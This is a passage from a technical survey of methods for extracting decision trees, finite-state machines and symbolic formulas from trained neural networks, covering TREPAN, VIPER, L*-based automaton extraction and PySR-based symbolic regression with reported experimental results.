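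Craven's 1996 experiments used 10,000 labelled inputs per node and allowed up to 31 internal nodes. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% for promoters to 96.8% for voting. On NETtalk, TREPAN reached 91.0% with about 69 conditions, whereas Craven's unit-by-unit rules had used more than 600 to reach 91.5%. The promoter trees were harder to read than their average of 11.7 internal nodes suggests, because they averaged 105.5 conditions, or about nine per test. C4.5's trees had only seven conditions in total. Craven points out that the promoter networks give weight to many of the 57 features, and a function like that is hard to express in a small tree.

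A low fidelity score may also exaggerate how much a tree gets wrong. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that forecast the dollar-German mark exchange rate, and considered only whether the rate would go up or down. The first node brought fidelity close to 80%, and further nodes added almost nothing. Yet in simulated trading, the five-node tree earned nearly as much profit as the network. Most of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down". The tree matched the network much better on larger movements.

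### Soft decision trees

TREPAN fixes each test before moving on to the next, so a poor choice near the root stays in the tree. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, train all the tests together by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Gradient descent needs outputs that change gradually with the weights, so their tree replaces yes/no tests with probabilities. A node sends input x to the right with probability

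p = σ(x·w + b)

where σ is the logistic curve, w is a list of weights with one for each input value, and b is a bias. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, so two right turns with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to their leaf with probability 0.72. To classify an input, the tree uses only the most probable leaf.

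The user chooses the depth in advance, and training adjusts every node and leaf at once. Frosst and Hinton found that some nodes got stuck sending almost all inputs down one branch, so they added a penalty for uneven splits that is weaker at deeper nodes.

The network contributes soft targets, which are the probabilities it assigns to each class. For an image labeled "3", its output might be 90% for "3" and 9% for "8", so the tree can also learn from the image's resemblance to an 8. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone. It reached 96.76% with targets that combined the labels and the network's predictions. The network itself scored 99.21%, so the combined targets closed about half of the gap. The gains were similar on two other data sets: from 78.63% to 80.60% for predicting the outcome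 of Connect Four games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% for recognizing letters from measurements of their shape. The networks used to train the letter tree scored 95.9%, so most of that gap remained.

All of these figures are accuracies. Frosst and Hinton intend the tree to replace the network, and they don't report how often the two agree. Whether the tree counts as a short symbolic description is also debatable. The path to one leaf passes through eight nodes, each with a weight for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so explaining one prediction takes over 6,000 numbers. People can make sense of them only because each node's weights form a picture, which they wouldn't if the inputs were 784 unrelated measurements. In a smaller tree, for example, the node that separates 3s from 8s detects ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

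Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate than using only the most probable one, but then the explanation has to include every node in the tree. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) adds a penalty that concentrates each prediction on a few leaves. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the penalty raised the paper's measure of how far five leaves account for half of a prediction from 0.10 to 0.85.

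### Trees that copy a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a network to choose actions from a description of the current state, favouring choices that lead to more reward over time. The resulting mapping from states to actions is called a policy. In 1996, Craven extracted a tree from a network whose policy decided when elevators should stop in a simulated ten-storey building. The tree had four internal nodes and 14 conditions, and it chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of states, depending on the traffic. Most of the disagreements were in states where the network gave stopping and continuing about equal ratings.

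Craven recorded those states while the network was in control. As Bewley pointed out, a tree that took over would soon reach different states, and its errors could multiply. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives a known bound on how much worse the tree can do. Suppose the tree errs in a fraction ε of the states the network visits, a run lasts T steps, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. The tree's total loss can then exceed the network's by as much as T²ε, because about Tε errors occur and each can spoil the rest of the run. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which is the loss from failing at every step.

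The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It puts the tree in control, records the states the tree reaches, and labels each state with the action the network would have chosen. It then adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the tree's errors lead to.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger's trees were much larger than necessary because DAgger treats all errors alike. Their method, VIPER, also uses the network's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. It gives every state a weight:

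weight = value of the network's own choice − value of the worst action

VIPER weights each state by the difference in value between the network's chosen action and the worst action. If those values are 100 and 98, the weight is 2. In a state where the worst action lets a balanced pole fall and so has a value of 0, the weight is 100. VIPER samples the training data for each new tree in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 50 times as often as the first. The tree then uses its limited nodes for states where a mistake does the most harm.

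Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which choosing a policy by plain agreement with the network gives the wrong one. The network's policy goes left along a corridor, turns off at one junction and collects a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the junction, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees at almost every step, but reaches a different reward that is less than one point below T.

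In the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459. Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, was harder. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network, 4,014 against 4,189.

A tree with 769 nodes is too large for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer can check. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. An automatic prover found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle would swing back and forth and might miss the ball. The researchers added one node to correct this and proved that the new tree never loses. The original network didn't fail from that position, so the flaw came from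 extraction. The network might have had other flaws, but there was no practical way to check.

VIPER's weighting makes sense for a tree that will replace the network but is less suitable for one meant to explain it, because the tree can differ from the network wherever the choice of action matters little. Li and colleagues also object that some states the tree reaches during training influence its structure even though they would never arise with the network in control. Their alternative uses only states from the network's own runs and penalizes each wrong action by the estimated reward it would lose. That objective alone works only for large trees, so for small ones they add a penalty for actions that differ from the network's.

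Later work has found other weaknesses. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if no tree can approximate the network's policy well, the extracted tree performs badly, even though a tree might have represented a different policy well. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. VIPER is still a common starting point, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents acting together.

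### Training the network to suit a small tree

All of these methods start with a network that has already been trained. But networks with very different weights can be about equally accurate, and a small tree may fit some of them much better than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore change how the network is trained. During training, they fit a tree to the network's current predictions, compute the average number of tests before a leaf, and add a multiple of that number to the error being minimized. They call this tree regularization. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), points out that the settings for fitting the tree must stay fixed so that the tree keeps matching the network closely. Otherwise a short but inaccurate tree would lower the penalty.

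Gradient descent can't use this count directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues train a second, small network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it. They retrained the estimator only once every 25 passes through the data, so a pass took just 4% longer on average in their speech-recognition experiment.

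The experiments on tree regularization used recurrent networks on artificial sequences, hospital records of patients with sepsis or HIV, and speech. The accuracy measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every positive case ranks above every negative one. On the artificial sequences, tree regularization reached an AUC of nearly 0.9 with an average path of 10 tests, while networks trained with ordinary penalties on weight size needed paths of more than 25. Across 12 prediction tasks, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples.

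A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees. He thought the tree that predicted the need for a ventilator was sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was odd because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of dying. Wu and colleagues treat this as a clue about factors missing from the data. But the fidelity they report for hospital deaths is 81%, the lowest of the 12, so the strange branches may come from the tree rather than the network.

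Schaaf and colleagues objected in 2019 that training two linked networks is slow and takes careful tuning. They proposed L1-orthogonal regularization, a penalty that the computer can calculate directly from the weights:

λ₁ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights) + λ₂ × (distance of the weight vectors from being perpendicular and of length one)

The λs set the strength of each part. The first part pushes most weights to zero. A unit with only one non-zero weight depends on one feature, so an ordinary tree can express its boundary in one test. The second part prevents the units in a layer from all depending on the same feature. For two units with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0), which both use only the first feature, the distance is 2. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is zero.

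This argument is strongest for the first hidden layer. A unit in a later layer that sums two such units depends on two features again, so its boundary can be slanted. Schaaf and colleagues nevertheless report that their penalty produced smaller trees with higher fidelity than the alternatives, including tree regularization, on data sets of 150 to 100,000 examples with 4 to 50 features.

Both penalties must be applied during training, so they can't be used on a network that has already been trained. TREPAN's procedure works on existing classifiers, whether built in 1995 or 2026, provided that the inputs are a fixed list of meaningful features. Sequences are harder to handle. The trees of Wu and colleagues appear to test the measurements from a single time step, while their recurrent networks can also use earlier ones, which may explain some of the disagreement. For transformers, the 2026 method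 of Huang and colleagues extracts programs that can process sequences of any length.

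## Turning a sequence model into a finite-state machine

If-then rules and decision trees refer to a fixed list of inputs. A network that reads sequences has no such list, because one string may have three symbols and the next three hundred. One could treat each position as an input and write separate rules for each length, but even simple functions then need very long lists of rules. For example, suppose a function answers "yes" when a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. Strings of length 10 need 512 rules with ten conditions each, because changing any single letter changes the answer. Strings of length 11 need another 1,024 rules.

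A finite-state machine can check whether a string of any length has an even number of a's using two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state on each a, stays in the same state on each b, and outputs "yes" if it ends in "even". Most extraction methods aim for a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA has a finite set of states, a start state, exactly one transition for each state and symbol, and a subset of accepting states. The sets of strings that DFAs can recognize are the regular languages.

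Like the state of a finite-state machine, a recurrent network's hidden state carries information about the input so far, but it varies continuously, so an extraction method has to decide which hidden states to treat as the same machine state.

### Dividing the hidden-state space

The early methods relied on what *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis. When a recurrent network learns a regular language, its hidden states tend to form clusters, and these correspond to the states of the smallest DFA for that language. The best-known procedure comes from Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*:

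1. Divide the output range of each of the N hidden units, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the initial hidden state the start state of the machine.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol from that hidden state and record which cell it lands in as a transition. If the cell is new, add a state, and mark it as accepting if the network's answer there is "yes".
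4. Do the same for each new cell, always continuing from the first hidden state that reached it. Stop when no transition leads to a new cell.
5. Minimize the machine by merging states that give the same answers on every possible continuation.

The search visits only cells that the network reaches, usually a small fraction of the total. The result depends on q. Suppose a network with one hidden unit accepts strings that don't contain three 0s in a row. The unit's value is 0.1 at the start and after a 1, 0.35 after one 0, 0.6 after two in a row, and 0.9 after three, where it stays. With q = 4, each value has its own cell, and the procedure finds the correct four-state machine. With q = 3, the values 0.35 and 0.6 share the middle cell. The search enters this cell at 0.35, reads another 0, arrives at 0.6 and records a loop. It never reaches 0.9, so the extracted machine accepts every string.

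A very large q instead spreads one cluster of hidden states over many cells, because hidden values vary slightly from string to string. Minimization can merge these cells if they behave identically, but each cell's transitions come from a single hidden state, and small deviations can make those transitions differ.

Omlin and Giles tested this on a randomly generated 10-state DFA over the symbols 0 and 1. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets, and extracted machines with every q from 2 to 10. Some of the coarsest divisions gave machines that misclassified training strings. Often several others classified the whole training set correctly but disagreed elsewhere. One network produced three such machines, at q = 3, 6 and 8, and only the one from q = 3 was the DFA behind the data. Omlin and Giles therefore recommend raising q from 2 and keeping the first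 machine that gets every training string right, which in their experiments was also the smallest. These are the 1996 error rates on random strings of length 1,000, measured against the true language:

| Training strings | Network | First consistent machine | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
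| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With enough training data, the chosen machine classifies much more accurately than the network, so it is a good replacement for the network but a weaker explanation of it. In the first row, the two must disagree on at least 4.5% of the long strings, because the network is wrong that much more often. The selection rule uses only the true labels, whereas *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) selects for fidelity to the network. It clusters the hidden states with k-means and uses the smallest number of clusters that produces a machine matching the network on more than 99% of inputs.

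Equal intervals also become impractical as networks grow. Eight hidden units with q = 2 give 256 cells, but 50 units give about 10¹⁵. Vahed and Omlin (2004) warned in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* that the shortcuts needed to keep clustering computationally feasible can reduce fidelity. They inferred the machine from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

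### The L* algorithm

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns the smallest DFA for an unknown regular language by querying a "teacher". A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row is a string, each column is a suffix, and each entry is the answer for the string followed by the suffix. Some rows represent states, and the others extend those states by one letter. The table is closed when every extension has the same entries as some state, so that every transition has a destination. If two rows have the same entries, their extensions by the same letter must also have the same entries.

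For "an even number of a's", the table starts with the empty string, written ε, as its only state and the empty suffix as its only column:

| Row | Answer | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | state | state |
| a | no | extension, matches no state | state |
| b | yes | extension, same as ε | extension, same as ε |
| aa | yes | | extension, same as ε |
| ab | no | | extension, same as a |

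The first table isn't closed, because the extension `a` has the answer "no" and no state does. L* therefore adds `a` as a state and queries its extensions, `aa` and `ab`. Now every extension matches a state, and the table gives the transitions. From ε, the letter `a` leads to state `a` and `b` leads back to ε. From state `a`, the letter `a` leads to ε and `b` leads back to state `a`. This is the even/odd machine from the start of the section. L* found it with five membership queries, and an equivalence query then confirms it.

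Counterexamples matter when the table closes too early. If the language were "the number of a's is divisible by three", a and aa would both have the answer "no". The table would close with two states, and its machine would reject every string that contains an a. The teacher could then return aaa, which belongs to the language. This shows that a and aa lead to different states, because adding an a to each gives aa, which is a "no", and aaa, which is a "yes". L* adds the suffix a as a second column, which makes aa a third state. After two more extensions, the table closes with the correct machine.

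### Using the network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries only require running the network on a string. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues answer them with a second machine, the abstraction, which they build by applying Omlin and Giles's procedure to a very coarse division of the hidden-state space that starts as a single cell.

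The method explores the abstraction and L*'s machine side by side while running the same strings through the network. It watches for two conflicts:

- **The network and L*'s machine give different answers to a string.** The string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to extend its table.
- **One cell corresponds to two different states of L*'s machine.** That machine is minimal, so some suffix must separate the two states. The method appends the suffix to both of the strings that led to the cell and runs them through the network. If L*'s machine misclassifies either one, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, and the method splits it.

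In the even/odd example, the network's hidden states after the empty string and after the string a both fall in the single starting cell, but L*'s machine is in "even" after the empty string and "odd" after a. The network agrees with L*'s machine on both strings, accepting the empty string and rejecting a. The cell is therefore too coarse, and the method splits it to separate the two hidden states.

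Most splits add exactly one cell, so the number of cells doesn't depend directly on the number of hidden units. The first split instead cuts along about ten of the hidden state's dimensions, because otherwise the method may accept a tiny, wrong machine. Extraction ends when the search finds no more conflicts or runs out of time.

Every counterexample found this way is a string that the network and L*'s machine classify differently, and L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it. But the method can't guarantee that the final machine is equivalent to the network. The abstraction and L*'s machine may match each other while the network differs from both on a string the search never tried.

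The 2018 experiments used GRUs and LSTMs, two common types of recurrent network. The method found the correct machine in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of small languages. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random languages whose smallest DFAs had 5 or 10 states. With a 30-second limit, 36 extractions produced a machine for exactly the target language. Most of the others timed out with machines that still agreed with their networks on more than 99% of test strings, but some of these machines were much larger than necessary. The machine extracted from one GRU had 155 states, though the target language needed only 10. Another extraction stopped too early, with two states for a five-state language.

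For comparison, Weiss and colleagues ran the method of Omlin and Giles on the same kind of network with q = 2. It hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. They were missing so many transitions that they could process almost no strings of length 1,000.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Three of the networks classified all of their training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. L* found errors in every one:

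| Language | Training strings | Machine after at most 400 seconds | Wrongly accepted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 134 states, close to random on training strings | 25.net |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, mixed with letters | 20,000 | 118 states | aca11 |
| Lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | 20,000 | 441 states | A list with no closing bracket |

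The search took 1.6 seconds to find an error in the email network, the string 25.net, which has no @ sign. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no errors, probably because few random strings look anything like an email address. Weiss and colleagues conclude that people should be very cautious about relying on test scores.

The digits network shows that a few errors can make the extracted machine much larger. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct machine for the intended language. Both this machine and the network classified all 22,000 training and test strings correctly. The search continued for another 85 seconds, found the counterexample aca11, and rejected this machine. The final machine has 118 states and follows the network's quirks more closely, but few people would want to read it. L* cannot treat a counterexample as noise, so if a network has learned its language imperfectly,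 the extracted machine keeps growing until time runs out. The list of counterexamples may then be more useful than the machine.

### Counting and nesting

No DFA can recognize balanced brackets of unlimited depth, because it would need a different state for each depth. For example, three closing brackets complete the string after three opening brackets but not after four, so the machine must be in different states in the two cases. With one type of bracket, each extra level requires one more state. With two types, the state must also record the order of the open brackets, and there are 511 possible sequences of them up to depth 8.

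Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and balanced brackets nested up to 11 deep. L* produced a series of machines, each correct to one more level of nesting than the last. For both networks, the extracted machines reached depth 8 within 400 seconds and agreed with the network on 99.98% of training strings. Near the end, the search for counterexamples also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead, extraction reached only depths 2 and 3.

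A person can guess from this series of machines that the network is counting brackets, but none of the machines expresses the general rule. A program with an integer variable can express it, which is one reason to convert hidden states into integers and bits, as a later section describes.

### Moore machines from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it carries from one symbol to the next. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) therefore treats the activations just before the final multiplication as the state computed from the whole string so far. The rest of the method follows Weiss and colleagues. A Moore machine is a DFA whose states can have any label, not just "accept" or "reject", so it suits transformers that predict, for example, which symbols may come next.

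Adriaensen and Maene note that Zhang and colleagues, working at the same time, extracted a DFA less directly, from a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer. Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA's states correspond to the internal states of the recurrent network, not those of the transformer.

In their own experiments, they trained one-layer transformers on strings of length 32 and tested them on strings of length 100. Each transformer had to predict a target machine's current state at every position. They did three training runs for each of seven languages. For six of the languages, extraction recovered the target machine in 17 of the 18 runs, usually within a third of a second.

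The seventh language was Parity, the strings with an odd number of 1s. Its DFA is the even/odd machine with the accepting and rejecting states swapped. Extraction recovered this DFA in two of three runs, even though the transformers hadn't learned the language. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and were right on only 46% of the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted machines agreed with them on 50% of those positions, no better than guessing. The equivalence check had evidently covered only short strings, on which the transformers did behave like the two-state machine. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method is faithful when the transformer has learned its language. But it's impossible to tell from the extracted machine alone whether the transformer has done so, so the two also need to be compared on long strings.

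In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene used extraction to explain a failure in transformers trained only on strings that belonged to the language. For the language of strings made up entirely of 1s, the transformers scored 0% on the last ten positions of test strings. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly and lacked the "garbage state" that a DFA enters once a string can no longer be valid. Valid strings never reach this state, so the transformers had no examples of it. Sequence accuracy, a common score, can hide the problem because it counts a string as rejected once the model marks one symbol as invalid and ignores its later predictions.

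### Weighted automata and language models

Language models assign probabilities to strings. A DFA can't represent these probabilities, but a weighted automaton can, because each of its transitions has a weight. It computes a string's value by multiplying the weights along each path that reads the string, including a starting and a final weight, and adding up the products. For example, a one-state automaton might have a starting weight of 1, transition weights of 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b, and a final weight of 0.2 for stopping. It gives the string ab a probability of 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03.

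Researchers had already extracted weighted automata from recurrent language models, as *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) records. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to extract them from a one-layer transformer. They first rewrite attention as a recurrent calculation that goes through the string, updating a running total of the attention weights and a running average of the information. The weights depend on the attending position, so each new position requires a fresh pass over the string.

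The second step, spectral learning, uses a table much like that of L*. The rows are prefixes, the columns are suffixes, and each entry is the model's numerical output for the combined string. In L*, the number of states is the number of distinct rows, but here it is the table's rank, which is the number of rows left after removing any that are weighted sums of the others. A weighted automaton with finitely many states can compute a function exactly only if this rank is finite. Agarwal and colleagues cap the length of the prefixes and suffixes and approximate the table by one of a chosen rank. They also describe a statistical test that uses samples from a model to check whether its distribution is close to a weighted automaton's.

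The table is the main obstacle to applying this to a real language model. It has a row for every possible prefix up to the maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

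## Fitting equations to a network's components

Finite-state machines suit networks that read symbols. Many networks instead take measurements, such as positions and speeds, and output other measurements. A decision tree can only approximate a smooth relationship between them with a series of flat steps, while an equation can often state it in one line.

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits recorded inputs and outputs. It finds both the form of the equation and its constants, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the constants of a form chosen in advance, such as a straight line. Scientists often use symbolic regression on raw observations, but the inputs and outputs can also come from a trained network or from one part of it.

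### How PySR searches

A common tool for this is PySR, an open-source program first released in 2020. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) explains that PySR stores each formula as an expression tree, in which every node is an operation, a variable or a constant. The formula 3a² − b becomes a tree of seven nodes: a minus sign, two multiplications, the constant 3, two a's and b. By default, a formula's size is its number of nodes, but users can make some operations count for more.

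The number of possible trees is enormous. The longest formula in a standard physics benchmark has 40 nodes, and Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, calculate that there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label a tree of that one shape. They also note that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best formula. PySR uses an evolutionary search, which offers no such guarantee:

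1. **Start.** Create 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes, such as 3.2 + x.
2. **Select.** Pick a few formulas at random from a population and compare their errors, with a penalty for sizes that are already common there. The best one usually wins.
3. **Change.** Copy the winner and mutate the copy, or cross it with another formula. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.
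4. **Tidy up.** After many such rounds, simplify the formulas algebraically and adjust their constants with a numerical optimizer.
5. **Record.** Save the most accurate formula found so far at each size, move some formulas between populations, and return to step 2.

A mutation of 3a² − b might turn the minus into a plus or add a new term. Crossover swaps branches between two formula trees. If 3a² − b and 2 + sin(b) exchange a² and sin(b), the results are 3 sin(b) − b and 2 + a². PySR alternates between phases in which it accepts many changes that make a formula worse and phases in which it rejects most of them. Replacing the oldest formula, even if it isn't the worst, also keeps a population from settling on one form too early.

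The constants need their own optimization step because a formula with the right form can fit badly when its constants are wrong. If the search proposes 0.1a² − b when the correct formula is 3a² − b, the proposal may fit worse than a formula with a quite different form. The optimizer can change 0.1 to 3 directly, while random mutations might take a long time to reach the right value.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula may be one mutation away from a useful one. In Cranmer's example, x·x − x·x simplifies to zero, but if PySR doesn't simplify it, the next mutation might turn it into x·x − x·y.

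The output lists the best formula found at each size. The user still has to pick one from the Pareto front, and a later section compares ways to choose.

### Putting a formula in place of a component

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, built a software package around PySR that extracts formulas from networks. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a component of the trained network that has few inputs, because the search grows rapidly with the number of variables.
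2. Run sample data through the whole network and record the numbers that enter and leave the component.
3. Run PySR on these records, once for each of the component's outputs.
4. Choose a formula from each list and put the formulas in the network in place of the component.
5. Fine-tune the rest of the network while the formulas stay fixed, so that the other weights can compensate for errors in the formulas.

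The last step is possible because gradients can pass through an equation as easily as through a layer of units. The researchers can skip steps 4 and 5 if they only want to read the formula.

Fitting one component at a time makes the search much smaller. Suppose the true relationship applies one unknown function to the output of another, and each function has N candidates. A search on the original data has to consider both functions together, which gives N² combinations. If the network has a separate component for each function, PySR can fit them one after the other and consider only 2N candidates. With a million candidates for each function, that is two million formulas instead of a trillion. This is possible because the network supplies the values that pass between the two functions, which the original data don't contain.

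The benefit depends on whether the network's components match the functions a person would want to separate. Nothing makes an ordinary network divide its computation that way. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, fitted formulas to every layer of small feedforward networks at once. Each layer gets a single formula f, and w × f + b approximates the output of each unit, with a separate w and b for each. This keeps the surrogate short, but it can describe a layer accurately only if the outputs of all its units vary together. A layer whose units respond to different features would need several formulas.

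### Force laws from graph networks

The approach became known through work on networks whose structure does match the problem. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks on simulations of interacting particles. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some functions over others that would fit the same data. In a graph network, the bias is that each pair of particles interacts separately and the effects then add up:

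acceleration of particle i = node(i, sum over j of edge(i, j))

The edge model is a small network that takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The node model is another small network that converts the sum of the messages into an acceleration. Training doesn't require the edge model to compute a force, but the formulas fitted to it turned out to be the known force laws. Tan and colleagues recount that the same method also produced a new formula for the density of dark matter around clumps called halos, which was more accurate than the hand-designed formulas.

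The 2020 paper includes an argument for why messages should resemble forces, which Tan and colleagues repeat. Leave mass aside, and let e₁ and e₂ be the messages from two neighbours. In Newtonian mechanics, the total force is the sum of the two separate forces, so an accurate node model must satisfy

node(i, e₁ + e₂) = node(i, e₁) + node(i, e₂)

The node model is therefore linear in the messages. If a message contains as many numbers as the force has dimensions, this relationship can be inverted, so each message is a linear transformation of the true force. In two dimensions, for example, the first number in a message might be 2Fx + Fy instead of Fx.

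Tan and colleagues tested this in 2026 on simulations of four particles in two dimensions. They used four forces (between electric charges, from springs, and two that fall off as 1/r and 1/r²) and five versions of the network. For each combination they fitted formulas to two numbers in the message, which makes eight formulas for each version:

| Version of the network | Formulas with the right form, out of 8 | Prediction error, 1/r² force | Prediction error, springs |
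|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers per message | 4 | 24.07 | 0.24 |
| 100, with a penalty on their size | 6 | 21.67 | 0.20 |
| 100, with random noise added in training | 4 | 57.80 | 7.29 |
| 2 numbers per message | 8 | 25.25 | 0.16 |
| Pruned to 2 numbers during training | 8 | 23.77 | 0.23 |

The count includes formulas with a small extra constant and formulas that leave out one direction of the force. The networks in the first and fourth rows predict the 1/r² accelerations about equally well, but even by this generous count, only the one with two-number messages gives the right form every time. The first network can spread the force across many of its 100 numbers, and the argument about linear transformations no longer applies. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether PySR will find a short formula inside it.

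Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to find the right message size without knowing it in advance. But they also say the pruning continues until the messages match the dimensions of the system, so it isn't clear how the method would stop on an unfamiliar problem. They also helped the search by giving PySR the horizontal, vertical and total distances (Δx, Δy and r) as variables. They report that symbolic regression on the raw data, without a graph network, failed to find the forces.

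The next table shows part of one list from PySR, for the pruned network and the 1/r² force. Here m₂ is the mass of the particle that sends the message. The table omits overall multipliers and an added constant of about 0.08.

| Size | Form of the formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant only | 0.0888 |
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 |
| 14 | m₂ Δx / r³ | 0.0513 |
| 16 | m₂ (Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 |
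| 18 | m₂ (Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 |

The formula of size 18 has the right form. A force of strength 1/r² along the line between two particles has components Δx/r³ and Δy/r³, and this number in the message is a mixture of both. The two extra nodes in the last row barely reduce the error.

Two details of the formula come from the network, not the physics. First, the formula omits the receiving particle's mass, although the force depends on it. Acceleration is force divided by that mass, so the edge model can work in accelerations without changing the network's predictions. Second, the added constant of 0.08 implies a push that never fades with distance. It does no harm here because every particle receives exactly three messages, so the node model can subtract three times the constant. The linear argument rules out such constants only if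 the network would also be right about two particles on their own, a case that never occurred in training.

The formula for springs shows the same mixing of directions. For one number in the message, PySR found

(1/r − 0.9995)(1.856 Δx + 0.886 Δy) + 0.032

Apart from the small constant at the end, this is the force from a spring with a natural length of 1, which pushes when r is below 1 and pulls when r is above it.

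### Solutions of differential equations

Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to whole networks with only one or two inputs. These were physics-informed networks, which pay a penalty during training whenever their output violates a known differential equation. Each network had ten data points to learn from. The researchers then sampled 5,000 points from the trained network and gave them to PySR:

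| System | True solution | Formula from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave on a string | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two formulas are accurate enough to recover physical constants that the researchers had withheld from the network. The heat formula implies a diffusivity of 0.201, close to the true value of 0.200. The third formula omits the shift of 0.10 inside the cosine, but its slightly low frequency partly compensates over the sampled interval.

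These results are stronger evidence of PySR's precision than of discovery. Training had already given the networks the form of the differential equation and, for the oscillator, its constants. The formulas solve equations the researchers already knew, and a physicist could have derived them on paper. The network's contribution was to turn ten data points into as many as PySR needed.

### A formula that beat its network

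The Lorenz system is a harder test, because its behaviour is chaotic and small errors grow quickly. Three quantities change at rates given by

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and disguised it by using random weights to mix its three quantities into ten. Their network compresses the ten numbers back to three with a linear layer. A small feedforward network predicts how fast the three numbers change, and a second linear layer converts the result back to ten. The linear layers can't represent the dynamics, so the feedforward network must represent them. Tan and colleagues then used PySR to replace the feedforward network with three formulas built from addition, subtraction and multiplication, each with at most 35 nodes.

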